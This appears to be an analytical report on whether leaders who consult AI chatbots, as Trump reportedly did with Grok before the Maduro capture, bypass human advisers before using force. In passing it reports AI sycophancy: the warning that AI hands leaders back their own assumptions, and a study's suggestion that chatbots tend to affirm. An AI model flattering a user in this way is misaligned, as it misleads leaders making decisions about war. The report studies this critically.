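# AI consultation and the shrinking of leaders' advisory circles

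## What advisers do when a leader considers using force

Heads of state and government who are considering military force normally first consult ministers, generals, intelligence officials, lawyers and sometimes a predecessor. They can now also ask an AI system such as ChatGPT or Grok, which will make the case for or against almost any course of action within seconds. President Donald Trump reportedly asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026).

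One fear about leaders consulting AI is that it will make wars easier to start. The argument has three steps. Leaders use AI for advice on force, the AI replaces conversations with people instead of adding to them, and leaders who talk to fewer people move to force sooner, or go further, because nobody is there to slow things down. Each step can be true without the next. A president might question a chatbot every night and still meet with the same generals every morning. Or AI might replace some advisers without bringing war any sooner, because those advisers were the ones urging it.

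A leader's *advisory circle* consists of the people the leader actually consults before a decision, whatever their formal posts. It can include a friend the leader phones the night before an air strike and exclude a defence minister who learns of the strike from the news. The *interagency process* is a more formal routine by which ministries, the armed forces and intelligence agencies comment on options before they reach the leader. Both produce *friction*, meaning the delays, objections, reviews and refusals that stand between a leader's wish and carrying it out. *Escalation* is any step that raises the violence, scope or stakes of a conflict, such as a first missile strike or sending ground troops into a war already under way.

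Advice can also fail when every adviser is present. The psychologist Irving Janis used *groupthink* to describe a close group's drive toward agreement, which suppresses doubts and alternatives. AI systems tend toward *sycophancy*, agreeing with the user or producing whatever the user seems to want. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warned that AI could amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

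### How consultation should run

In a cabinet system such as Britain's, the prime minister governs through senior ministers who are collectively responsible for what the government does. They argue in private, then defend the decision in public or resign. A prime minister contemplating war would ordinarily bring the question to cabinet or a small cabinet committee, hear from the chief of the defence staff and the heads of the intelligence agencies, and ask the attorney general whether the use of force would be lawful. These steps are mostly a matter of convention. No statute requires a British prime minister to hold a cabinet vote before sending troops, but one who loses the ministers' support can lose the job.

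In the United States, cabinet secretaries work for the president, who can dismiss them, and the National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947, exists to advise the president. *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum President Trump signed on the day he returned to office, sets out four levels through which a question should pass. Policy Coordination Committees, made up mostly of assistant secretaries, draw up options and analysis. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-in-commands, checks that work. Cabinet members then meet as the Principals Committee and look for consensus. If they fail to reach it and a voting member formally dissents, the matter goes to the council itself, which the president chairs. The council's staff, which the administration later cut heavily, must consider a full range of views and options,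 assess the risks and costs of each option, and report disagreements among senior officials accurately.

The national security adviser decides who attends National Security Council meetings and may take the need for secrecy into account. The council meets when the president seeks its members out, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* The memorandum does not require a president to convene anyone before ordering a strike, and it has no provision on AI. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, wrote of the first Trump administration's version that the formal arrangements may not matter if the real decisions happen elsewhere.

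### Five things advisers do

Advisers do several jobs, the simplest of which is supplying information. A defence chief knows which squadrons could fly this week, and an ambassador may know whether a neighbouring government will close its airspace. Insiders know different things, and in *War and the Inner Circle*, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders (2015) treats what they know as a form of power, since an official with an unwelcome fact can pass it to a colleague or to Congress. To get useful answers, a leader usually has to tell advisers something of the plan, which they could pass on too. In December 1964, after a set of key decisions on Vietnam, Lyndon Johnson ordered his secretaries of state and defence and the director of the CIA to confine the substance "as narrowly as possible" to people with an immediate working need to know.

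Advisers also object to using force. In mid-1965 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, wrote a paper urging a compromise that would let the United States cut its losses in Vietnam. On 1 July the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told President Johnson that the secretaries of state and defence wanted the paper discussed only among Johnson, themselves, Ball and Bundy. They thought it "exceedingly dangerous to have this possibility reported in a wider circle". Johnson agreed to keep the meeting small. The historian David Kaiser, whom Saunders cites, adds that one purpose was to stop the secretaries' sceptical subordinates from voicing their doubts in front of the president. Ball's objection reached Johnson, but Ball had no allies in the room, and the escalation went ahead that summer.

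Reviewing a plan's legality and feasibility differs from objecting to it, because a reviewer doesn't need an opinion on whether the war is wise. A lawyer checks what authority the president has, and a logistics officer checks whether the fuel will arrive. The American memorandum gives the president's counsel and the council's legal adviser standing invitations to council meetings, and it requires the staff to offer options that are "operationally feasible". Reviews take time, and they sometimes find that a plan is unlawful or unworkable.

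Officials who dislike a policy can drag their feet or quietly undermine it when they carry it out, which makes it less likely to succeed and more damaging to the leader. They can also refuse outright, and American officers are obliged to obey only lawful orders. Officials do not always restrain leaders, though. Henry Cabot Lodge, John F. Kennedy's ambassador in Saigon, pushed for a coup against South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, harder and faster than Kennedy might have liked, and Diem died in the coup.

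Kennedy chose Lodge partly for the fifth job, political cover. The White House aide and historian Arthur Schlesinger reported that Kennedy saw advantage in "implicating a leading Republican in the Vietnam mess". Kennedy had also turned to Dwight Eisenhower, his Republican predecessor, to shield the administration from criticism after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. When Lodge left Saigon in 1964, Johnson overrode key aides and sent Maxwell Taylor, the top US general, because Taylor could give "the best protection" against people who wanted to make the war a political issue. An adviser who gives cover shares the blame if things go badly, and his known support makes the policy look respectable to other politicians.

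### Advisers as people a leader must win over

Saunders builds these observations into a theory of how democracies go to war. In the usual models, a leader plays two games, one against the foreign adversary and one before the voters at home. She adds an "insiders' game" between them. By insiders, or elites, she means people with authority in their field and some access to the state's decisions and information. In decisions to use force, these are chiefly legislators, senior officials and military commanders. Voters know little about foreign policy and take their cues from people who know more, so when those people agree, the attentive public generally goes along. A leader who keeps the insiders in agreement can therefore mostly keep the public in the background.

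Such people differ from voters in four ways. Their views on force differ from the public's and are often more hawkish. Each holds far more power than any single voter. They have information, which they share with one another and the press. And there are few enough of them that a leader can bargain with them individually. They can hurt a leader directly, by holding up a bill or obstructing a policy, or indirectly, by raising public alarm. The leader therefore has reasons to make concessions to some, co-opt others and withhold information from the rest.

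During the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson shut the military chiefs out of crucial decisions while hinting that they might get more of what they wanted later. Their chairman, Earle Wheeler, was unhappy that Johnson would not call up the reserves. In July 1965 Johnson stood directly in front of him and got a nod of assent to the escalation plan, a scene one onlooker compared to watching a lion-tamer. J. William Fulbright, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, steered the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution through the Senate without key information about the naval incident behind it. The need for unity later made it harder to change course. According to the historian George Herring, even when the military approach was plainly failing, senior officials avoided discussing a change of strategy for fear of setting off a debate.

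Saunders offers the article as a test of plausibility, and it covers only one country and, in any detail, one war. Johnson also spoke unusually frankly about domestic politics on tape, which makes his motives easier to trace than most leaders'. Historians still disagree about how much choice he had. Francis Bator, his deputy national security adviser, argued that retreat from Vietnam in 1965 would have killed Johnson's domestic programme, while Fredrik Logevall has argued that Johnson's political position was strong enough to allow it. Both accept that Johnson believed retreat would hurt him politically at home, and the theory depends on that belief.

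Her 2024 book, *The Insiders' Game*, extends the argument to other American wars. According to the summary on New Books Network's *The Insiders' Game*, the main constraints on war come from elites (presidential advisers, legislators and military officials) rather than the public. At the book's launch, recorded in Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024), she said presidents cannot escape these people, who sit in the Oval Office or write the reports that reach it. She also said that elites can make it easier to go to war as well as constrain leaders, and that on balance the bargaining favors force. This counts against the hope that more advisers mean fewer wars.

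The tilt toward force works differently by party. A Democratic president, afraid of looking weak, brings hawks into the administration and then has to listen to them. Staying out of a war would be safest with a famous hawk's endorsement, which is very hard to get. Fighting what looks like a small war can seem easier, but the war then grows. Saunders calls this the doves' curse and finds it in Korea and Vietnam. Republican presidents face less resistance going in, since they can win over doves with small concessions, such as a promise to seek authorisation from Congress. Saunders calls this the hawks' misadventure, and her example is Ronald Reagan's intervention in Lebanon in the early 1980s. The defence secretary and the joint chiefs opposed the deployment and tried to limit the troops' rules of engagement. Reagan did not want to leave even after the bombing of the marine barracks in October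 1983, but his own side eventually persuaded him that Lebanon was becoming a political liability.

Whether advisers push a leader toward force or away from it depends on who they are. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, who broadly accepts the theory, pointed at the launch to Kennedy's decision in 1962 not to attack Soviet missile sites in Cuba "when the elite told them he should". More unusually, Joe Biden narrowed the range of views around him to end a war. By Saunders's account, he had picked people he knew would go along with a complete withdrawal from Afghanistan, which he carried out in 2021.

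### Which jobs an AI could take

Information is the easiest of the five to hand over to an AI. Military staffs build courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses, and *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system that was given this task at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. An AI can also draft a legal opinion or check a timetable, but it has no information about a broken radar that no one has entered in a database, and no official has signed the result.

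An adviser who objects to a war offers an argument and can also put pressure on the leader. A chatbot can write as good a case against a war as Ball did, perhaps a better one, at any hour. But a president can close the window or rephrase the question until they get an answer they like. Johnson's cabinet secretaries thought Ball's paper was dangerous because word of it might reach people who could act on it. A chatbot has no post to resign and no friends in the Senate. It also can't give a leader cover in Eisenhower's sense, because it has no reputation to lend and takes no share of the blame, although a leader might still cite its analysis as proof of having been careful.

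Even if AI takes over only the fact-finding, it can disrupt the other four jobs, because the same people do several of them. A general whom the president summons to say how many ships are in the Caribbean learns that the president is interested in the Caribbean. He can then object, warn the lawyers or call a senator. If the president gets the number from a machine, the general doesn't learn of that interest and so doesn't object, though nobody set out to silence him. In the terms of Saunders's theory, a leader who shuts people out loses their knowledge and their goodwill. AI reduces the loss of knowledge but not the loss of goodwill.

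How much that changes is an open question, since Johnson narrowed his audience to four advisers without AI. The armed forces also have to hear about a war eventually, because they fight it. But by then the president has already decided, and a general who thinks the decision is a mistake has to argue against an order, which is much harder than advising a president who is still deciding.

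## Known cases of leaders consulting AI, and what counts as a bypass

A leader *bypasses* people by asking an AI a question that would otherwise have gone to them, and then not asking them. Showing a bypass therefore requires evidence that the leader would have asked a particular person or office if there had been no AI, and that the leader did not ask them this time.

A diary, visitor log or witness can show that a leader left someone out, but establishing what the leader would have done without the AI is much harder. The leader's past habits are the best evidence. If a prime minister rang the chief of the defence staff before three earlier operations, but typed the same question into ChatGPT before the fourth, the AI probably replaced the call. Where nobody has recorded a habit, it helps to ask whose job it was to answer the question, though this is weak evidence on its own because leaders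 often ignore the responsible official.

Some cases look like a bypass but fail the test. If a president up at two in the morning asks a chatbot a question that would never have reached the staff, the chatbot adds a source without replacing an adviser. A leader may also shut out a minister out of dislike or fear of leaks, and happen to use AI in the same month. The advisory circle has then shrunk, which counts as *narrowing* if it lasts, but AI didn't cause it.

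The test can also miss a reduction in consultation when no adviser is excluded. A leader who already has an answer from an AI may still call in the defence minister, but only to ask how soon the ships can sail. The minister then has no say on whether they should sail at all. This is *substitution*, meaning use of AI that reduces human consultation without a full bypass.

Whether AI use bypasses advisers also depends on how the AI enters the decision. A bypass is easiest when leaders type a question themselves, because colleagues may never learn of it. A second opinion, which checks advice that people have given or are about to give, adds to consultation by definition, but it may replace the outsider or sceptic whom a careful leader would have called after hearing from the official adviser. When staff use AI, the leader still talks to a person, and anyone the AI displaces is someone the aide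 would have called. A government can also give an AI a formal seat in meetings, so that the ministers present all get the same answer and can dispute it.

### Trump, Grok and the capture of Maduro

The fullest account of a leader asking an AI about the use of force comes from *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile published on 1 October. It reported that Elon Musk, whose company developed the chatbot Grok and who had advised President Trump earlier that year, returned to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a secret meeting. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduced the profile's three paragraphs on what followed. Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. At the time, he was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their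 president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present said Grok replied that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall.

American forces captured Maduro a few weeks later, and Trump spoke to the press about it on 3 January 2026 (Ma, 2026). People celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

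The prediction was right but easy to make. Many people can celebrate the fall of an unpopular ruler while others fight for him, and the reported answer did not cover whether the army would resist or who would govern afterwards. It is not known whether Trump asked Grok about either question. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, took over.

The account of the exchange rests on one anonymous official. TIME printed no response to it from the White House, Musk or his company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026). In TIME's follow-up on 30 October, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, Cortellessa (2026) again relied on an official who had been in the room. Trump has confirmed only that he uses AI. When reporters aboard Air Force One asked him in September 2026 how he uses it, he replied, "Well, I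 don't want to tell you that" (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). No evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

Trump clearly had human advisers on Venezuela. Vice President JD Vance told a White House briefing that the administration had kept the matter "very tight", sharing it only with cabinet-level figures and some other officials, according to Mediaite's *‘Do Not Invite’*. Press reports describe months of planning, which was probably well under way when Musk visited. No published account identifies who briefed Trump on Venezuelan opinion or shows whether he had already heard the same prediction from the CIA or the State Department.

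Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, oversaw the American intelligence agencies and was the official most responsible for answering the question Trump put to Grok. The administration reportedly kept her out of all of the planning. The Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard booted from Venezuela plans* attributed this to her earlier opposition to American military involvement in Venezuela, and said White House aides joked that her title, DNI, stood for "do not invite". *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was among those who wanted her excluded, and that in the last days of preparation she was posting photographs of herself on a beach in Hawaii. Vance called the reports "completely false".

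Even if these claims were true, Gabbard's exclusion would not count as a bypass, because people shut her out over her opinions during months of planning that probably began before the Grok session. Trump had also dismissed her judgement before. Some months before he ordered the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, she testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and he responded, "I don't care what she said." He did not need a chatbot to do without her advice. Access to Grok may have made her absence easier to accept, but nobody has reported that it did.

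Two Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, drew a different comparison in a letter published by House Judiciary Democrats (2026). They told Trump that he had "consulted Grok—but not Congress" before attacking Venezuela, and demanded that the White House preserve its chatbot records. The constitutional complaint is fair, but it is weak evidence of a bypass, since a president doesn't normally go to Congress to learn how the people of Caracas would feel, and presidents were using force without congressional approval decades before chatbots existed. Trump did say he had spoken to one group of outsiders, American oil companies, "before and after" the operation, according to The New Republic's *You Won’t Believe Who Trump Told About Venezuela Attack Ahead of Time*.

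Musk, who owned the product and had large business interests of his own, sat beside Trump as he questioned it. The session was therefore partly a meeting with a human adviser who held no government post, which enlarged the advisory circle for a few hours. The episode is good, if thinly sourced, evidence that a president asked an AI about a military operation weeks before ordering it, but not that he bypassed a particular person he would otherwise have asked.

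### Kristersson's second opinion

In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often used AI services, including ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, mainly for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done in a similar position and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics immediately objected, including Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, who said that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots.

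Kristersson said he used chatbots for a second opinion, which suggests that they added to the advice he already had. Swedish law also requires the government to make decisions collectively, with at least five ministers present, so a chatbot can't eliminate consultation among ministers. Still, a prime minister could put the question "should we think the complete opposite?" to a sceptical colleague or an opposition leader, who could argue the contrary case as George Ball did for Lyndon Johnson in 1965. It is not known whether Kristersson consulted fewer such people after he began using chatbots, and he did not connect the habit with any decision on defence.

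### Lee Jae Myung asks Gemini

On 21 October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini on X, under a heading that said he had asked it. Two new agencies had replaced the old prosecution service, one to investigate serious crimes and one to bring cases to court, and their heads were attending cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians said this would compromise the agencies' independence. The answer Lee shared called their objections unconstitutional and a sophistry.

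The president's opponents described it as close to a bypass of his advisers. *"Gemini Said So?"* (Kim, 2026) reported that the interim leader of a small opposition party asked where the president's aides had gone, leaving only the president and a chat window. The next day, *Gemini Says to Resume Lee's Trial* (Kim, 2026) reported that the leader of the main conservative party said ministers watched only the president's mouth while the president watched only social media and AI.

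The dates don't support them, because Lee had made the decision and the case for it before Gemini came into the public argument. On 30 December 2025, almost ten months before he posted Gemini's answer, Lee told the heads of agencies under the ministries to attend cabinet, and the acting prosecutor general began attending in January. On 13 October 2026, eight days before the post, Lee defended the practice in front of his ministers, citing the same article of the Government Organisation Act that Gemini's answer relied on. *Lee: Cabinet Attendance Is Natural Under the Constitution* (Moon, 2026) sets out this sequence. Lee's office said that he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

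South Korea has a ministry whose job includes interpreting statutes for the government. Perhaps Lee would have asked it for a written opinion if Gemini had not been available, though he may have asked it anyway. The post used an AI's answer as public support for a choice already made, a little like the political cover that Kennedy wanted from Eisenhower. This worked badly, because a critic put her own question to Gemini and got an answer that supported the opposite view.

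### What aides ask

Most of the other reported cases involve people who work for a leader. On the evening of 3 December 2024, about two hours before President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, the head of his security service's bodyguard division apparently asked ChatGPT about martial law, its declaration and the dissolution of the National Assembly. Police recovered the queries from his phone, and South Korean newspapers reported them in early 2025. He reportedly told investigators that he had searched only after the announcement and that the recorded time was wrong.

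Even if the time is right, Yoon did not ask the questions, and nothing suggests that he saw the answers. His own consultation that night was limited for other reasons. He met with a group of ministers for a few minutes, and several of them objected. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office in April 2025, found that this was not a real cabinet deliberation. The case does illustrate how consulting AI can help keep a plan secret, since an official who wanted to know whether the president may dissolve parliament would ordinarily have to ask a lawyer, who would wonder why he was asking.

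In November 2026, an aide to British prime minister Andy Burnham consulted ChatGPT about a speech while on a train to Cardiff. A fellow passenger took photographs, which *The Mail on Sunday* printed. The newspaper said the aide wanted ideas for making the speech more emotive. According to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, Downing Street replied that the aide had asked for comments on a finished draft, that none of the suggestions went into the speech, and that Burnham writes most of his own speeches. The case involved only a speech, and at most the chatbot did work that a colleague could have done.

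Earlier in 2026, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Raskin and Garcia, who took the story from CNN, pointed out that boarding the ship could have started a war with China. No leader bypassed anyone in this case. The chatbot's mistake came up through the ordinary channels as an analyst's finding, and officials caught it before anyone boarded the ship. If the analyst's superiors had also been relying on chatbots, they might have missed it. A leader can therefore consult the same people as before and still receive AI-made advice without knowing it.

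Senator Tommy Tuberville told *The Washington Post* in August 2026 that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects like Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Without ChatGPT, probably nobody would have had the job of briefing him on those drives. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff left text written by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in the summary of an amendment to a defence bill. Han reported both cases.

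### A seat at the cabinet table

The United Arab Emirates announced the most formal arrangement. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also be an advisory member of the Ministerial Development Council, which prepares business for the cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies. The system would analyse decisions as these bodies made them and give technical advice.

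Nothing in the announcement removed a minister or an official. In principle a seat like this is the use of AI least likely to cause a bypass, because everyone at the table can see what the system produced and challenge it. But ministers might stop bringing their own analysts, or hesitate to contradict a system that the prime minister installed. Little is public about how the arrangement has worked since January 2026, so the plan is mainly evidence of what one government intended. It also covers general government business, while decisions about war in the Emirates lie mainly with the president and the ruling family of Abu Dhabi.

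Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, went further in September 2025, when he presented a chatbot called Diella as a minister in charge of public procurement. He said he wanted it to displace officials who take bribes for contracts. No comparable proposal for decisions on the use of force has become public.

### How far the record goes

These cases leave little doubt that heads of government use AI in their work. Kristersson and Lee said so openly, and Trump has admitted it without giving details. The strongest written evidence concerns a lower-ranking minister, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. In March 2025 *New Scientist* obtained his ChatGPT history through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department said his use of ChatGPT did not substitute for the advice he routinely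 received from officials. That is probably true, but a list of prompts can't confirm it. That would require comparing the prompts with Kyle's diary to see whether his requests to officials fell.

Surveys show how common the tools are among public employees generally. Jonathan Bright and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 938 British public service professionals for a 2024 paper and found that 22 per cent were actively using generative AI. The figure is now old, and it covers people in schools, hospitals, social work and the emergency services, whose work doesn't involve decisions about going to war. Asking national security advisers or senior military staff whom they had stopped consulting would be far more useful.

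Trump's question about Maduro is the only one of these cases in which a head of government reportedly asked an AI about a military operation before ordering it. None of the cases involves an identified person whom the leader would have asked if not for the AI. Gabbard comes closest, but her colleagues had reasons unrelated to Grok for excluding her.

That absence is weak evidence, because a bypass is hard to see. The known cases became public because an official talked, the police searched a phone, a passenger had a camera or a president boasted. Gabbard's exclusion leaked because many people knew of it and some of them found it funny. A general whom the president would have called but didn't has nothing to leak, and a leader who asked an AI alone and told nobody would not appear in the record. So the known cases can't show that bypasses are rare, and they give no grounds for saying that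 one has happened.

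## Why a leader with AI might consult fewer people

There is no confirmed case of a leader using AI to bypass advisers, so the expectation that AI will shrink advisory circles rests on an argument about incentives and on evidence from companies whose staff use AI every day. Consulting advisers takes a leader's time and carries several risks. A chatbot provides part of what advisers provide and avoids most of these drawbacks, so a leader who has one may decide that some conversations are no longer worth having.

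### What it costs to ask people

A chatbot answers a prime minister's questions about a naval blockade at once, but to get the military's view, the prime minister has to find an hour when the right people are free, wait while they prepare, and listen to a briefing that may cover familiar ground.

Everyone a leader consults learns that the leader is asking. Some may tell a journalist, and the story could warn the enemy or opponents at home. An adviser can also keep the secret but still use it, since a minister who hopes to replace the prime minister will remember who hesitated. A chatbot has no career to advance and no rival to tell, although the company that runs it may store the conversation.

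Asking colleagues for help can also be embarrassing. According to research reviewed in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng et al., 2026), people who do so risk looking incompetent and may feel they owe a favour. Asking a chatbot in private avoids both problems. A president who has forgotten which militia holds a port may prefer typing the question to asking it in front of the joint chiefs.

Advisers bring the outlook of their institutions. An air force chief is likely to see targets that aircraft could hit, and a foreign minister is likely to see room for talks. To correct for this, a leader has to hear from several advisers, which takes more time and makes a leak more likely. A chatbot gives one answer that seems independent of any department, even if its training has slanted it.

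Advisers also disagree with the leader, which is unpleasant and can become a liability. If a leader goes to war against the defence minister's written advice and the war goes badly, the minister's memo will probably become public. The leader can avoid this risk by not asking for the minister's advice.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the drawbacks of consulting a particular adviser, described above, total 5 units for a leader. The benefits total 10 units, with 6 from information, 2 from dissent and 2 from political cover. Asking leaves the leader 5 units better off, so the leader asks.

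Now an AI supplies 80 per cent of the information for free. The adviser's information is then worth only 1.2, and the whole conversation is worth 5.2. That is slightly more than 5, so the leader still asks.

A leader who gives dissent no value would have consulted the adviser before AI, when the adviser was worth 8 to the leader and consulting cost 5. With AI, the adviser is worth only 3.2 and the cost is still 5, so the leader stops asking. The AI does not replace the adviser's objections, which this leader had heard only because they came in the same conversation as information the leader wanted.

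In general, a leader keeps asking as long as

(1 − s) × I + D + P > C

where I, D and P are the values the leader puts on the adviser's information, dissent and political cover, C is the cost of asking, and s is the share of the information that AI supplies. With the numbers above, the leader who ignores dissent stops once AI supplies more than half of the information. The leader who values it holds out until AI supplies about 83 per cent. Changing the other numbers changes the outcome:

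| Case | Adviser's value before AI | Adviser's value with AI | Cost of asking | With AI, the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader values dissent | 10 | 5.2 | 5 | still asks |
| Leader ignores dissent | 8 | 3.2 | 5 | stops |
| Leader values dissent, but a leak would ruin the operation | 10 | 5.2 | 9 | stops |
| Leader ignores dissent, but needs twice as much cover | 10 | 5.2 | 5 | still asks |
| Leader ignores dissent, but AI also makes consulting cheaper | 8 | 3.2 | 3 | still asks |

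Secret operations are the most worrying case. Even a leader who wants to hear objections may stop asking for them when a leak would do great damage, as it would before a surprise attack.

Whether a leader keeps consulting an adviser also depends on what the adviser offers. A regional analyst who brings 6 units of information and nothing else was worth consulting before AI, but is worth only 1.2 afterwards, so both leaders drop the analyst. A leader may still consult a senior minister whose support protects the leader. The advisory circle could therefore lose experts while its politicians remain.

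The example treats an adviser's contributions as separate items that add up, but in practice they are hard to separate, since an objection is often a fact the leader had not thought to ask about. The fifth of the information that the AI misses could also be the most important part. The leader's decision to consult an adviser depends on how much they think the AI covers, which may be more than it does. How AI advice compares in quality with a human adviser's is a separate question.

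### Whether AI can stand in for a colleague

The best evidence that AI lowers the value of a human partner comes from a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025). Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals each spent a day developing solutions to real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing which had involved AI.

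Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.) One person with a chatbot therefore did about as well as two people without one. Adding a partner raised scores by 0.24 for people without AI, but by only about 0.02 for people with it.

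The averages don't show everything a partner added. About 6 per cent of proposals from individuals without AI ranked in the top tenth. Proposals from pairs with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to rank that high, while the gain for individuals with AI was small and could have been due to chance.

In the same study, when working without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose marketable ones, but with AI the difference disappeared. A leader could likewise hope to get the defence ministry's and the foreign ministry's perspectives from AI alone. Individuals with AI also had larger increases in enthusiasm, energy and excitement than pairs without it, and their anxiety and frustration fell.

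Pairs without AI were better at choosing among their own ideas. Everyone began by writing down five ideas and choosing one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37 per cent for people with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest, only as a possible explanation, that a chatbot "tends to affirm", whereas a human teammate brings friction and dissent. Participants may not have used the chatbot when choosing, however. People with AI still ended up with better proposals, because all of their ideas were better to start with. But a head of government in a crisis often already has a list of options and mainly has to choose among them.

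The researchers decided who worked alone, so the experiment measures how much a partner contributed but not whether anyone would choose to work without one. It also covers only ideas and information, since nobody at Procter & Gamble needed a partner's political support and partners had no secret sources to share. The experiment used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models a leader could use in late 2026, so the results probably understate how much of a partner's contribution AI can now match.

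### Whether people ask each other less

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Claude had become the first place they took questions that used to go to colleagues. One employee sent 80 to 90 per cent of questions to Claude but was also asking "way more questions" than before, so colleagues may not have been getting fewer. Colleagues would get as many as before if the employee's total had grown fivefold at 80 per cent, or tenfold at 90 per cent, but the employee gave no total.

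Another employee said that Claude had cut their dependence on the team by 80 per cent, but that the remaining 20 per cent was crucial and they still talked to people about it. About half of the staff reported no change in how they worked together. Others said they worked far more with Claude than with any colleague, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them with questions less often.

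Anthropic sells Claude, its employees' responses were not anonymous, and those with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to respond. The employees also knew Claude better than almost any politician does. Their questions suit a chatbot unusually well because the answers are usually in code it can read, whereas nobody can look up whether a foreign army will fight.

In an experiment, Chow and colleagues gave 248 American office workers ten short scenarios each about preparing a presentation due that day, some done with AI and some without. Participants then rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. Using AI lowered the average rating by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was 0.41 for brainstorming and 0.26 for checking a draft. The drops for looking up facts and seeking reassurance were small enough to be due to chance.

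This doesn't quite fit the worked example, in which AI replaces only the facts an adviser provides. Even before AI was involved, participants wanted a colleague's help least with facts, and AI instead reduced their desire for help with ideas and criticism. If leaders react the same way, AI will mainly replace conversations in which people propose options and find faults in a plan. Those conversations are closer to dissent than to information, so the example may understate the loss.

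People's willingness to ask a colleague did not clearly change when the AI had access to the company's internal documents, or when it did the whole task instead of helping. A leader might therefore feel less need for advisers even when using a public chatbot that has seen no intelligence reports. People who used AI privately were about 0.3 points less willing to ask a colleague than people whose colleagues could see the exchange, which gives some support to arrangements like the Emirati cabinet's.

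The experiment recorded only intentions, which people don't always act on. Chow and colleagues also excluded anyone who supervised more than one person and anyone who distrusted AI, which rules out most people in positions like a prime minister's. The 21 participants who called themselves managers were half a point more willing than junior staff to ask colleagues. That group is too small to settle much, but its answers give no reason to think that people with authority stop asking sooner.

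Surveys suggest that the change has already begun. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) reports a survey of just over 1,000 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab. Twenty per cent said they habitually went to AI instead of colleagues, and 49 per cent said teammates came to them less often because those teammates went to AI first. The gap could mean that people notice the habit more easily in others than in themselves. Werdmuller's *AI can weaken relationships between people* (2026) cites what appears to be the same survey, and reports that workers who turned to AI instead of teammates had less trust and poorer coordination. The direction of cause is unclear, since people who don't trust their teammates have a good reason to ask a chatbot.

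If using AI does reduce trust, a few skipped conversations could lead to a lasting reduction in the number of people a leader consults. A leader who stops calling the chief of the defence staff gradually loses a sense of how that person thinks, and the next call becomes more awkward and less useful. In a survey reported by FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 46 per cent of respondents said they knew less about how their colleagues think and approach problems. The findings did not establish that AI weakens relationships at work.

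### What records of behaviour show

Studies that measure contact directly, instead of asking people about it, find little sign that it has fallen. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half, chosen at random, received Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Those with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, and regular users saved 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent. But they replied to about as many email conversations as before, and their time in meetings did not change. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of software developers, more than nine in ten reported no change in how often they met, whether or not they used AI frequently.

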